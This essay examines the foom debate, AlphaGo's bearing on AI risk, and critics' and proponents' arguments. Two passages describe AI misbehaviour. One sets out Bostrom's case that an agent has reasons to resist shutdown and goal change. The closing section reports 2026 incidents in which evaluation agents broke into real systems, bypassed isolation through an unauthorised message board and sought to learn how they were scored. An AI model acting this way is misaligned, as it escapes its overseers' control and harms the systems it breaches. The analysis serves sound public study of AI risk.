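| Would Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, lead to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no | Modern systems do not use it |
| Would AI come before computer copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky, who said yes | Brain copies were as distant as in 2008 |
| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Hanson, who said yes | Developers reuse and combine trained networks |
| Would improvements in one project help others? | Hanson, who said yes | Most of the field uses similar networks |
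| Would algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Hanson, who doubted it | Recent progress needed vastly more computing |
| Could good design replace human knowledge? | unclear | AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4 point in opposite directions |
| Would simple designs work across many fields? | unclear | Neither man had predicted it clearly |

The result on computing power was especially bad for Yudkowsky, who had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a person's. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power used to train leading systems doubled about every six months. Commenters disagreed about how much of the progress came from better algorithms, but hardly anyone defended Yudkowsky's guess.

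Commenters disputed other verdicts more seriously. One objected that developers mostly trained new language models from scratch, which is what Yudkowsky would have expected if learned knowledge is hard to transfer. Others replied that people could merge networks that shared the same early training, or train one model on another's output. Another commenter scored the debate differently, favouring Yudkowsky on very general designs and the early arrival of AI, and Hanson on computing, huge investment and large projects that sell their output to the world.

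On the role of human knowledge, the reviewer thought AlphaGo Zero gave Yudkowsky some support but later systems were evidence against him. AlphaStar had needed recordings of human games. The reviewer wrongly said the same of OpenAI's Dota 2 programs, which learned by self-play. Language models are the more important case because they learn from vast amounts of human writing. The reviewer noted that Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model listed 18 contributors for data, more than it listed for the design of the network.

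Language models have shown each man to be partly right. Hanson was right that a broad system needs a vast amount of detailed knowledge. He expected people to assemble it from many specialised tools, but training put most of it into the weights of one network with a fairly simple design. Yudkowsky was right that a simple design could cover many fields, but wrong to suggest that human knowledge would matter little. He did better on the assumption he had asked people to write down, because AI can absorb, in a single training run, a large share of what people have written.

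His prediction that one laboratory could pull far ahead has had mixed results. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented under the post that much of what it said about AlphaGo Zero also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, which used a simple design and a lot of computing power to outdo more specialised systems. He later estimated that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of its rivals. That is a real lead, but several companies now have comparable models. A lead of that size is also far from foom, which requires an advantage that grows too fast for anyone to catch up.

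*What are reasonable AI fears*, a 2023 discussion of an essay Hanson wrote after ChatGPT appeared, shows that he still rejected foom and still treated AI systems as comparable to workers and machines.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates two views that claims about superintelligence usually combine, one about where AI is heading and the other about how fast and how far it will go. Yudkowsky's reading of AlphaGo Zero was largely right about the direction, which was towards simple methods that work across many fields. Foom is a claim about speed. The spread of language models did not require it and does not rule it out for later systems.

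### The danger of hindsight

AlphaGo's strength as evidence about general intelligence depends on its likelihood ratio, which compares how probable its success was under each hypothesis. The arrival of broad AI systems soon afterwards does not raise that ratio. Suppose someone predicts rain because a coin landed heads, and it rains. The coin was still no evidence of rain, because it was just as likely to land heads on a dry day.

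Language models did not get their breadth from self-play, so someone who concluded in 2017 that self-play would soon produce general AI was wrong about the route, even if their date turned out better than Hanson's. Nielsen's broader claim was that neural networks could learn many kinds of judgement that nobody could write down. Language models are another example of this, so they confirm his hypothesis, although they don't show how much AlphaGo alone should have persuaded anyone in 2016.

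DeepMind draws a closer connection between AlphaGo and general intelligence. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) writes that AlphaGo still informs the company's work towards general AI. That is credible, since later systems such as AlphaProof reused AlphaGo's combination of learning and search. But DeepMind is not a neutral judge of how much its own most famous achievement showed at the time.

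A better way to estimate the ratio would be to collect many narrow successes and count how often their methods spread. In 2016 Hanson asked for a similar dataset of software projects, to show whether some AI innovations were unusually general and gave unusually large gains. Backgammon is a useful warning, because self-play worked there in the 1990s and no general AI followed for decades.

The same problem of inference returned in 2025, when companies trained language models to reason using tasks with checkable answers. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that people had high hopes because training models to follow instructions had improved their behaviour on almost everything users asked for, and training them to reason might do the same. The models became much better at mathematics, logic and programming,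 but were not suddenly able to book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company said this had lengthened their estimate of the time to general AI.

That employee had watched AI improve rapidly but reasonably concluded that general AI was further off, because the gains had spread less than expected. Models have improved since, but 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* still lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting general AI. Researchers now try to measure this gap by having AI managers run a real café and shop, where they deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

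## Do AlphaGo's limits bear on the risk from general AI?

The people who warned about general AI gave their reasons before AlphaGo existed. AlphaGo's limits could weaken those reasons only if the reasons depended on what AlphaGo or a similar program could do.

### The argument before AlphaGo

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defended two claims about very intelligent machines. The first, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to ends. A machine could have enormous skill of this kind and have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal. He thought a simple goal like that would be easier to give a machine than human values.

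According to the *instrumental convergence thesis*, some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so agents with quite different final goals will probably share them. A machine whose goal is to count sand can count more if it is still running next year, so it has a reason to keep people from switching it off. It also has a reason to keep them from changing its goal, because with a new goal it would no longer count sand. Bostrom allowed for exceptions. An agent might change its own goals, for instance, if that made others willing to trust it.

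In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) built a longer argument on these claims. A superintelligence is an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a premise-by-premise outline of the book, lists the other main steps. Intelligent machines can help improve machines, so progress could speed up. A superintelligent system would be able to take control of the world's resources, including people. It could probably also get around physical restrictions, so its designers would have to give it the right goals.

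Stuart Russell reached a similar conclusion from the ordinary practice of AI research. In a 2015 essay for the website Edge, he observed that researchers work hard on programs that maximise a score, but take the score as given. A better maximiser makes better decisions only if the score matches what people want. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes his argument that even a small mismatch could matter, because a system will often push things that don't count towards its score to extremes.

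Suppose a factory manager has 100 hours of labour a week and spends 60 on production, 25 on maintenance and 15 on cleaning. The manager asks a program to maximise this week's output, which rises with every hour of production. A weak program that tries only small changes might recommend 65, 22 and 13. A perfect one will recommend 100, 0 and 0. The perfect program does more damage, though nobody told it to neglect maintenance, because maintenance uses up hours and adds nothing to this week's output.

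In simplified form, the argument for general AI risk has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can build AI with broad abilities that exceed their own.
2. Its goals may differ from what people want.
3. A capable system with such goals has reasons to resist correction and gather resources.
4. So it could cause catastrophic harm, unless people find a reliable way to control it.

None of the premises is about an existing program. Bostrom had made the critics' main point himself. He wrote of the chess program, "It plays chess; it can do no other," and said that essentially all the AI systems then in use were narrow, although some of their components might be useful in a general one. He described the best Go programs as very strong amateurs that might beat the world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo did it much sooner, but it was still the kind of narrow system he had already described.

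| Premise | What AlphaGo's limits add |
|---|---|
| People can build broad AI | Little about whether they can, something about how soon |
| Its goals may differ from ours | Nothing, since DeepMind could state AlphaGo's goal exactly |
| It has reasons to resist correction | Nothing, since AlphaGo could not represent the possibility that someone would switch it off |

The last two rows don't support worries about general AI either. Neither AlphaGo's obedience nor its skill at Go showed whether a general system would obey people.

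### "It is too far off to worry about"

Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was the most persistent public critic of the risk argument in the year of the Seoul match. His June article in *Wired* was titled "Deep learning isn't a dangerous magic genie. It's just math". In a passage reproduced in the University of Washington's *Oren Etzioni in Wired* (2016), he granted that deep learning could beat the top human players at Go but called it "far from magic".

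The title alone is a poor argument, since a system can be both mathematical and dangerous. But his interview with Scientific American that autumn shows that he was mostly making a claim about timing. He said the risks Elon Musk talked about were "decades away if not centuries away". He also volunteered that, over a thousand years or the indefinite future, it was "absolutely" possible that AI would doom the human race. He objected to letting that possibility distract people from jobs, weapons and discrimination by algorithms.

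AlphaGo's limits do bear on the claim that general AI is close. *What AI needs is a dose of realism* (Webb, 2017) quotes Etzioni as saying that his six-year-old was much smarter than AlphaGo because the child could cross the street, "more or less". Anyone who had taken the win in Seoul as a sign that general AI was close should have expected it later after hearing this.

Etzioni also had better evidence of AI's limits than AlphaGo provided. His institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass a standard eighth-grade science test, and more than 780 teams had entered. None scored above 60%, even though the test used only multiple-choice questions. The best programs often relied on shortcuts. Asked whether a plastic spoon, a wooden fork or an iron bat conducts electricity best, a program could pick the bat because the words "iron" and "electricity" often occur together.

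That was a reasonable way to measure how far AI had to go, and the result in 2016 was clear. By 2019, though, Aristo, a program from Etzioni's own institute, scored more than 90% on questions of this type. Language models can now read a chapter of a book and answer questions about it, which was his example of something a ten-year-old could do but no program could. He was right that these abilities were missing, but they arrived within years, when his talk of centuries had allowed for many decades.

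Even if general AI is far off, that does not settle what people should work on first. The World Economic Forum's *Can artificial intelligence be ethical?* (2016) conceded that superintelligence might seem too distant to worry about, but argued that there was a case for starting to think about design. In the Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two proponents of the risk argument said they expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did. They wanted research to begin anyway because they thought that making such systems safe would take several decades.

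In the surveys in Bostrom's book, the experts' median estimates gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. If safety research started in 2014 and takes 20 years, it would finish in 2034, so by those estimates the chance that human-level AI would arrive first was somewhere between 10% and 50%. Bostrom thought the experts had given too little weight to late dates, which would lower that chance, but even a much smaller one would matter if the possible loss is human extinction.

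Early research may be about the wrong kind of system, and this gave critics who favoured waiting a better argument than the claim that general AI was far away. Much of the discussion in 2014 assumed a machine that tries to maximise an explicit goal. The first widely capable systems were language models, which learned by predicting text. Some of the early work still applies to them, but nobody in 2014 could have tested a safety method on one.

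Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, had argued for waiting by comparing worry about general AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. During the Seoul match Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, replied that it had taken only five months to go from landing one person on Mars to Mars being overpopulated, meaning the time between AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui and those against Lee. AlphaGo's progress in those months was in a single game and built on years of research, so it is weak evidence of how quickly general AI would improve. But it shows that experts can have very little warning between the first promising result and a much larger one.

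### Etzioni's survey and Russell's reply

In September 2016 Etzioni published an article in MIT Technology Review headlined *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. He based it on a survey, which AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes. In March the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had written on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are researchers with a long record of important work. It gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it, and 80 of them replied.

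| Answer | Share of replies | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that Etzioni had asked only about dates, not about a threat to humanity. He had then declared that 25 years was "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that those who expected a longer wait saw no threat. Russell, who did see a threat, had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey. He and Dafoe added that by Etzioni's reasoning, we should also ignore the dangers of climate change.

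Dafoe and Russell also quoted Bostrom's statement that an imminent breakthrough was "no part of the argument in this book". Etzioni had criticised Bostrom for relying on surveys of AI researchers, but Dafoe and Russell found Etzioni's results consistent with Bostrom's. Among the most-cited AI researchers in Bostrom's survey, the median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2050, then more than 25 years away.

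Müller and Bostrom ran those earlier surveys in 2012 and 2013 and describe them in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). The surveys did include a question about risk. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or extremely bad for humanity. This is better evidence about expert opinion on danger than Etzioni's survey, but not strong evidence. Only 29 of the 100 researchers in that group replied, and Bostrom warned against drawing strong conclusions from small and possibly biased samples.

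Dafoe and Russell were right about the main point, since 54 of the 80 fellows chose an answer that is compatible with any view of the danger. But the 20 who answered "never" rejected the first premise, at least for superintelligence, so they had no reason to fear it. Etzioni could have accurately claimed that a quarter of the fellows who replied thought the danger would never arise. His own account in Scientific American blurred the question further by describing it as one about a computer "as smart as people are in the broad sense". The fellows had answered a question about superintelligence, which is much harder to achieve, and many of them may have expected human-level AI sooner.

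In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He did not defend the headline, but he insisted that scientists should use data to assess claims about risk.

### "There is no danger"

Rodney Brooks went further than Etzioni, writing in his 2015 Edge essay that fears of AI systems conquering people or making them irrelevant were "not even remotely well grounded". He compared them to seeing a more efficient car engine and concluding that science fiction's faster-than-light warp drives would arrive soon.

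Brooks's distinction between performance and competence is an answer to people who fear general AI only because a computer won at chess or Go. It does not affect Bostrom's reasons for fearing general AI, because he had also warned that success at chess required much less general intelligence than people had once supposed.

The warp drive is a poor comparison in one respect. Physicists have strong reasons to doubt that anything can travel faster than light, whereas we know from human brains that general intelligence is physically possible. If Brooks meant only that machines would not have it soon, he was making another claim about timing. His essay does criticise expectations for "the next few decades", and it is much easier to defend if read that way.

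To show that there is no danger, a critic would have to attack one of the premises directly, for example with a proof that machines cannot exceed human abilities, good evidence that intelligent systems come to share human values as they improve, or a method of control that works however capable the system becomes. A list of things AlphaGo could not do provides none of these. Kambhampati called the threat arguments "far-fetched" in 2017 but offered none of these either.

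When people said general AI would never happen, Russell usually answered with a story about physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell put both dates on the slides for one of his talks, and he and Dafoe repeated the story when arguing against Etzioni. The story shows that an eminent expert's denial can be worthless, but not how often this happens, because Russell chose the example for its outcome and experts have also been right to dismiss many inventions that never worked.

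### The exact score in Go, and Tay

Another of AlphaGo's advantages is more closely connected to the risk argument. A game of Go ends with an exact result, and DeepMind wanted the program to get the best one. Quanta Magazine contrasted this with a self-driving car, which has to deliver its passenger, obey the law and give proper weight to human life in uncertain situations. The reporter compared writing a goal for the car to wording a wish for a genie.

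Pedro Domingos gave the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016, eight days after the match in Seoul ended. Tay was meant to engage people, and according to Domingos it learned that the best way to maximise engagement was "to spew out racist insults". Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Domingos's account is probably too simple. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by users who exploited a weakness in the program, and some of the worst messages were phrases that users had asked Tay to repeat. But Tay still illustrates his point, because a conversation can count as engaging even if Microsoft didn't want it.

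*The Fearless Side of the Great Debate* (2017) lists Domingos among the researchers who were sceptical of all fears about superintelligence, and reports that he sided with Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg when Zuckerberg and Musk argued about the subject in public. Yet Domingos's point about goals is also the second premise of the risk argument. Russell and the Quanta reporter both used the image of a genie who grants exactly what people ask for.

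The difficulty of specifying goals therefore has two opposite effects on the risk. It makes methods like AlphaZero's harder to use outside games, so broad AI becomes less likely or arrives later. It also makes broad AI, once built, more likely to pursue the wrong thing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone sees a 40% chance that people will build broad AI this century, and a 30% chance that its goals will be badly wrong if they do. The chance of both is 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. After learning how hard it is to specify goals, the person lowers the chance of broad AI to 20% and raises the chance of badly wrong goals to 60%. The chance of both is still 12%, so a critic who mentions only the first effect hasn't shown that the risk is lower.

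The first effect turned out weaker than the critics expected. Developers made language models useful by using a learned, imperfect measure of what people prefer, but that does not mean the measure is good enough to rely on when models become much more capable.

Even AlphaGo's precisely defined goal had a side effect that surprised people. DeepMind rewarded it for winning, so a win by half a point counted as much as a win by 50. Human players usually try to build a visible lead, and professionals watching the match thought some games were close until AlphaGo won them. Yudkowsky explained this the same way as the factory example. The size of the lead was not part of the goal, so AlphaGo gave up points for a slightly better chance of winning. This did no harm in Go, because DeepMind wanted only to win.

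In his Edge essay, Russell proposed addressing this problem by having machines learn what people value from observing them, as a household robot might learn about coffee by watching its owner make some in the morning. He noted that films and writing contain a vast record of what people do and how others react to it. He thought that learning human values was not intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works. Language models give this view some support, since they can usually predict what people would approve of. But a system that has learned human values may not act on them, and AlphaGo's success could not show whether it would.

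### Could any evidence count against the argument?

Sceptics could argue that the risk argument was not a scientific claim if no existing system could count against it. This was a better reply than pointing to AlphaGo's narrowness. Webb quoted Etzioni as complaining that neither the enthusiasts nor the fearful had data, and that the fearful relied on metaphor and "philosophical argumentation".

The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence raised a related objection. In *Review of Superintelligence* (2016), he wrote that Bostrom took technical terms such as "Bayesian rational agent" out of their proper setting, which made a woolly argument look technically supported. In *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), he compared intelligent machines with machine tools. Machine tools have long made other tools more precisely than any human hand could, and engineers can measure that precision as a tolerance.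 Lawrence thought that Bostrom, lacking a comparable measure of intelligence, drew on whichever aspects of it he needed and combined them into worst cases.

This criticism of the argument's precision is fair. Bostrom clearly defines intelligence as skill in choosing means to ends, but nobody could use that definition to measure how close a machine was to taking control of anything.

People who feared AI had also brought AlphaGo into the argument. Gleiser (2016), in *Is the Fear of Intelligent Machines Justified?*, complained of the "near-apocalyptic" tone of the news from Seoul, and Conn mentioned reports that many South Koreans feared AI more after the match. Some experts drew conclusions from AlphaGo too. Le Roux (2016), in *Rise of the Machines*, reported that Russell told the news agency AFP during the match that unexpectedly fast progress made the long-term question "more urgent". In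 January, in a post that user-inactivated copied to the discussion site Hubski, Yudkowsky had written that AlphaGo was a sign that little time remained, although Deep Blue's victory had not been.

These statements are about timing, so they are compatible with Bostrom's refusal to rely on a breakthrough. But anyone who thought AlphaGo's success meant that general AI was closer had to accept that its failures could mean it was further off. Yudkowsky partly accepted this. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added a note to his essay on the match, saying that the loss had at least partly invalidated the essay. He allowed that the close games might have been a quirk of AlphaGo's search instead of a sign of superhuman play.

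The premises were also more open to evidence than Etzioni suggested, though mostly evidence of a kind that a game program could not supply:

| Premise | Evidence that would have weakened it | Evidence that would have strengthened it |
|---|---|---|
| People can build broad AI | Larger networks still needed separate training for every task | One network applied its skills to tasks it had not practised |
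| Its goals may differ from ours | Stronger systems did what designers meant even when the score was faulty | Stronger systems exploited faulty scores more often |
| It has reasons to resist correction | General agents accepted correction even when it interfered with their task | General agents evaded restrictions that got in their way |

The premise in the first row could be tested at the time. In February 2018 DeepMind announced IMPALA, a system that learned 57 Atari games and 30 three-dimensional tasks. Quanta Magazine reported that it seemed to transfer knowledge, so that practice at one game improved its play at others. This was modest evidence for the premise, and more relevant than another win at Go would have been.

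For the other two rows, researchers needed systems that could understand a goal, notice a restriction and find a way round it. No such system existed in 2016, so the argument was more speculative than its defenders sometimes suggested. Part of it will also remain untestable. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible in principle, so examples of well-behaved machines would not refute it. For the same reason, it does little to help predict which goals a particular training method will produce.

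In a 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, Etzioni said what would change his mind. He proposed watching for "canaries", such as fully self-driving cars and AI doctors, whose arrival would show that human-level AI was getting close. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities. His proposal improved on the survey because events could prove him wrong. But *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that if the signs appear only shortly before general AI does, people who wait for them will start to prepare too late.

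### What the critics have said since

Yoshua Bengio has changed his position the most. In 2018 he stressed the difference between a perfect model of the world and a learned one. *Do people seriously worry about existential risk from AI?* says that he was not concerned about existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, until 2023, when he changed his stance and called for more effort to reduce it. He also signed a public statement on the risk, as did Russell and Bill Gates. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI designs.

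Bengio's earlier remark was about how well a technique would work outside games, and he did not have to withdraw it when he changed his mind about the risk from general AI. That change came after capable language models arrived, several years after AlphaGo, so it does not show that people should have been alarmed in 2016. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has remained a vocal sceptic of the risk.

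Brooks and Kambhampati have continued to argue that people overestimate AI, but their arguments are mostly about what it can do. Brooks later claimed that language models cannot reason, and Kambhampati and colleagues argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that these models need separate programs to check their plans. General agents now carry out long software projects, so the stronger versions of both claims have not held up well. Even if they were true, they would concern only the first premise. A system that cannot plan is not dangerous in the way Bostrom described, but this does not tell us what would happen if someone built one that can.

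Russell restated his argument in his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, from which he adapted *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*.

### Evidence from general agents

By 2026, researchers could test the second and third premises using agents built on general models. These agents can write software, use a network and pursue a task through many steps.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents which were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that hundreds had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

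Anthropic reported four similar incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its Claude models' instructions described a simulation, but a faulty setup had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

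Both companies had given their agents hacking tasks, so the break-ins do not show that AI systems seek power when nobody has asked them to attack anything. They are better evidence for the second premise, because the agents pursued their tasks in ways their developers had not intended. They give less support to the third, because the Claude models did not conceal anything, although OpenAI's agents got round a restriction by communicating with one another. AlphaGo could not have detected such a restriction, so its good behaviour in Seoul was not evidence of what a more general system would do.
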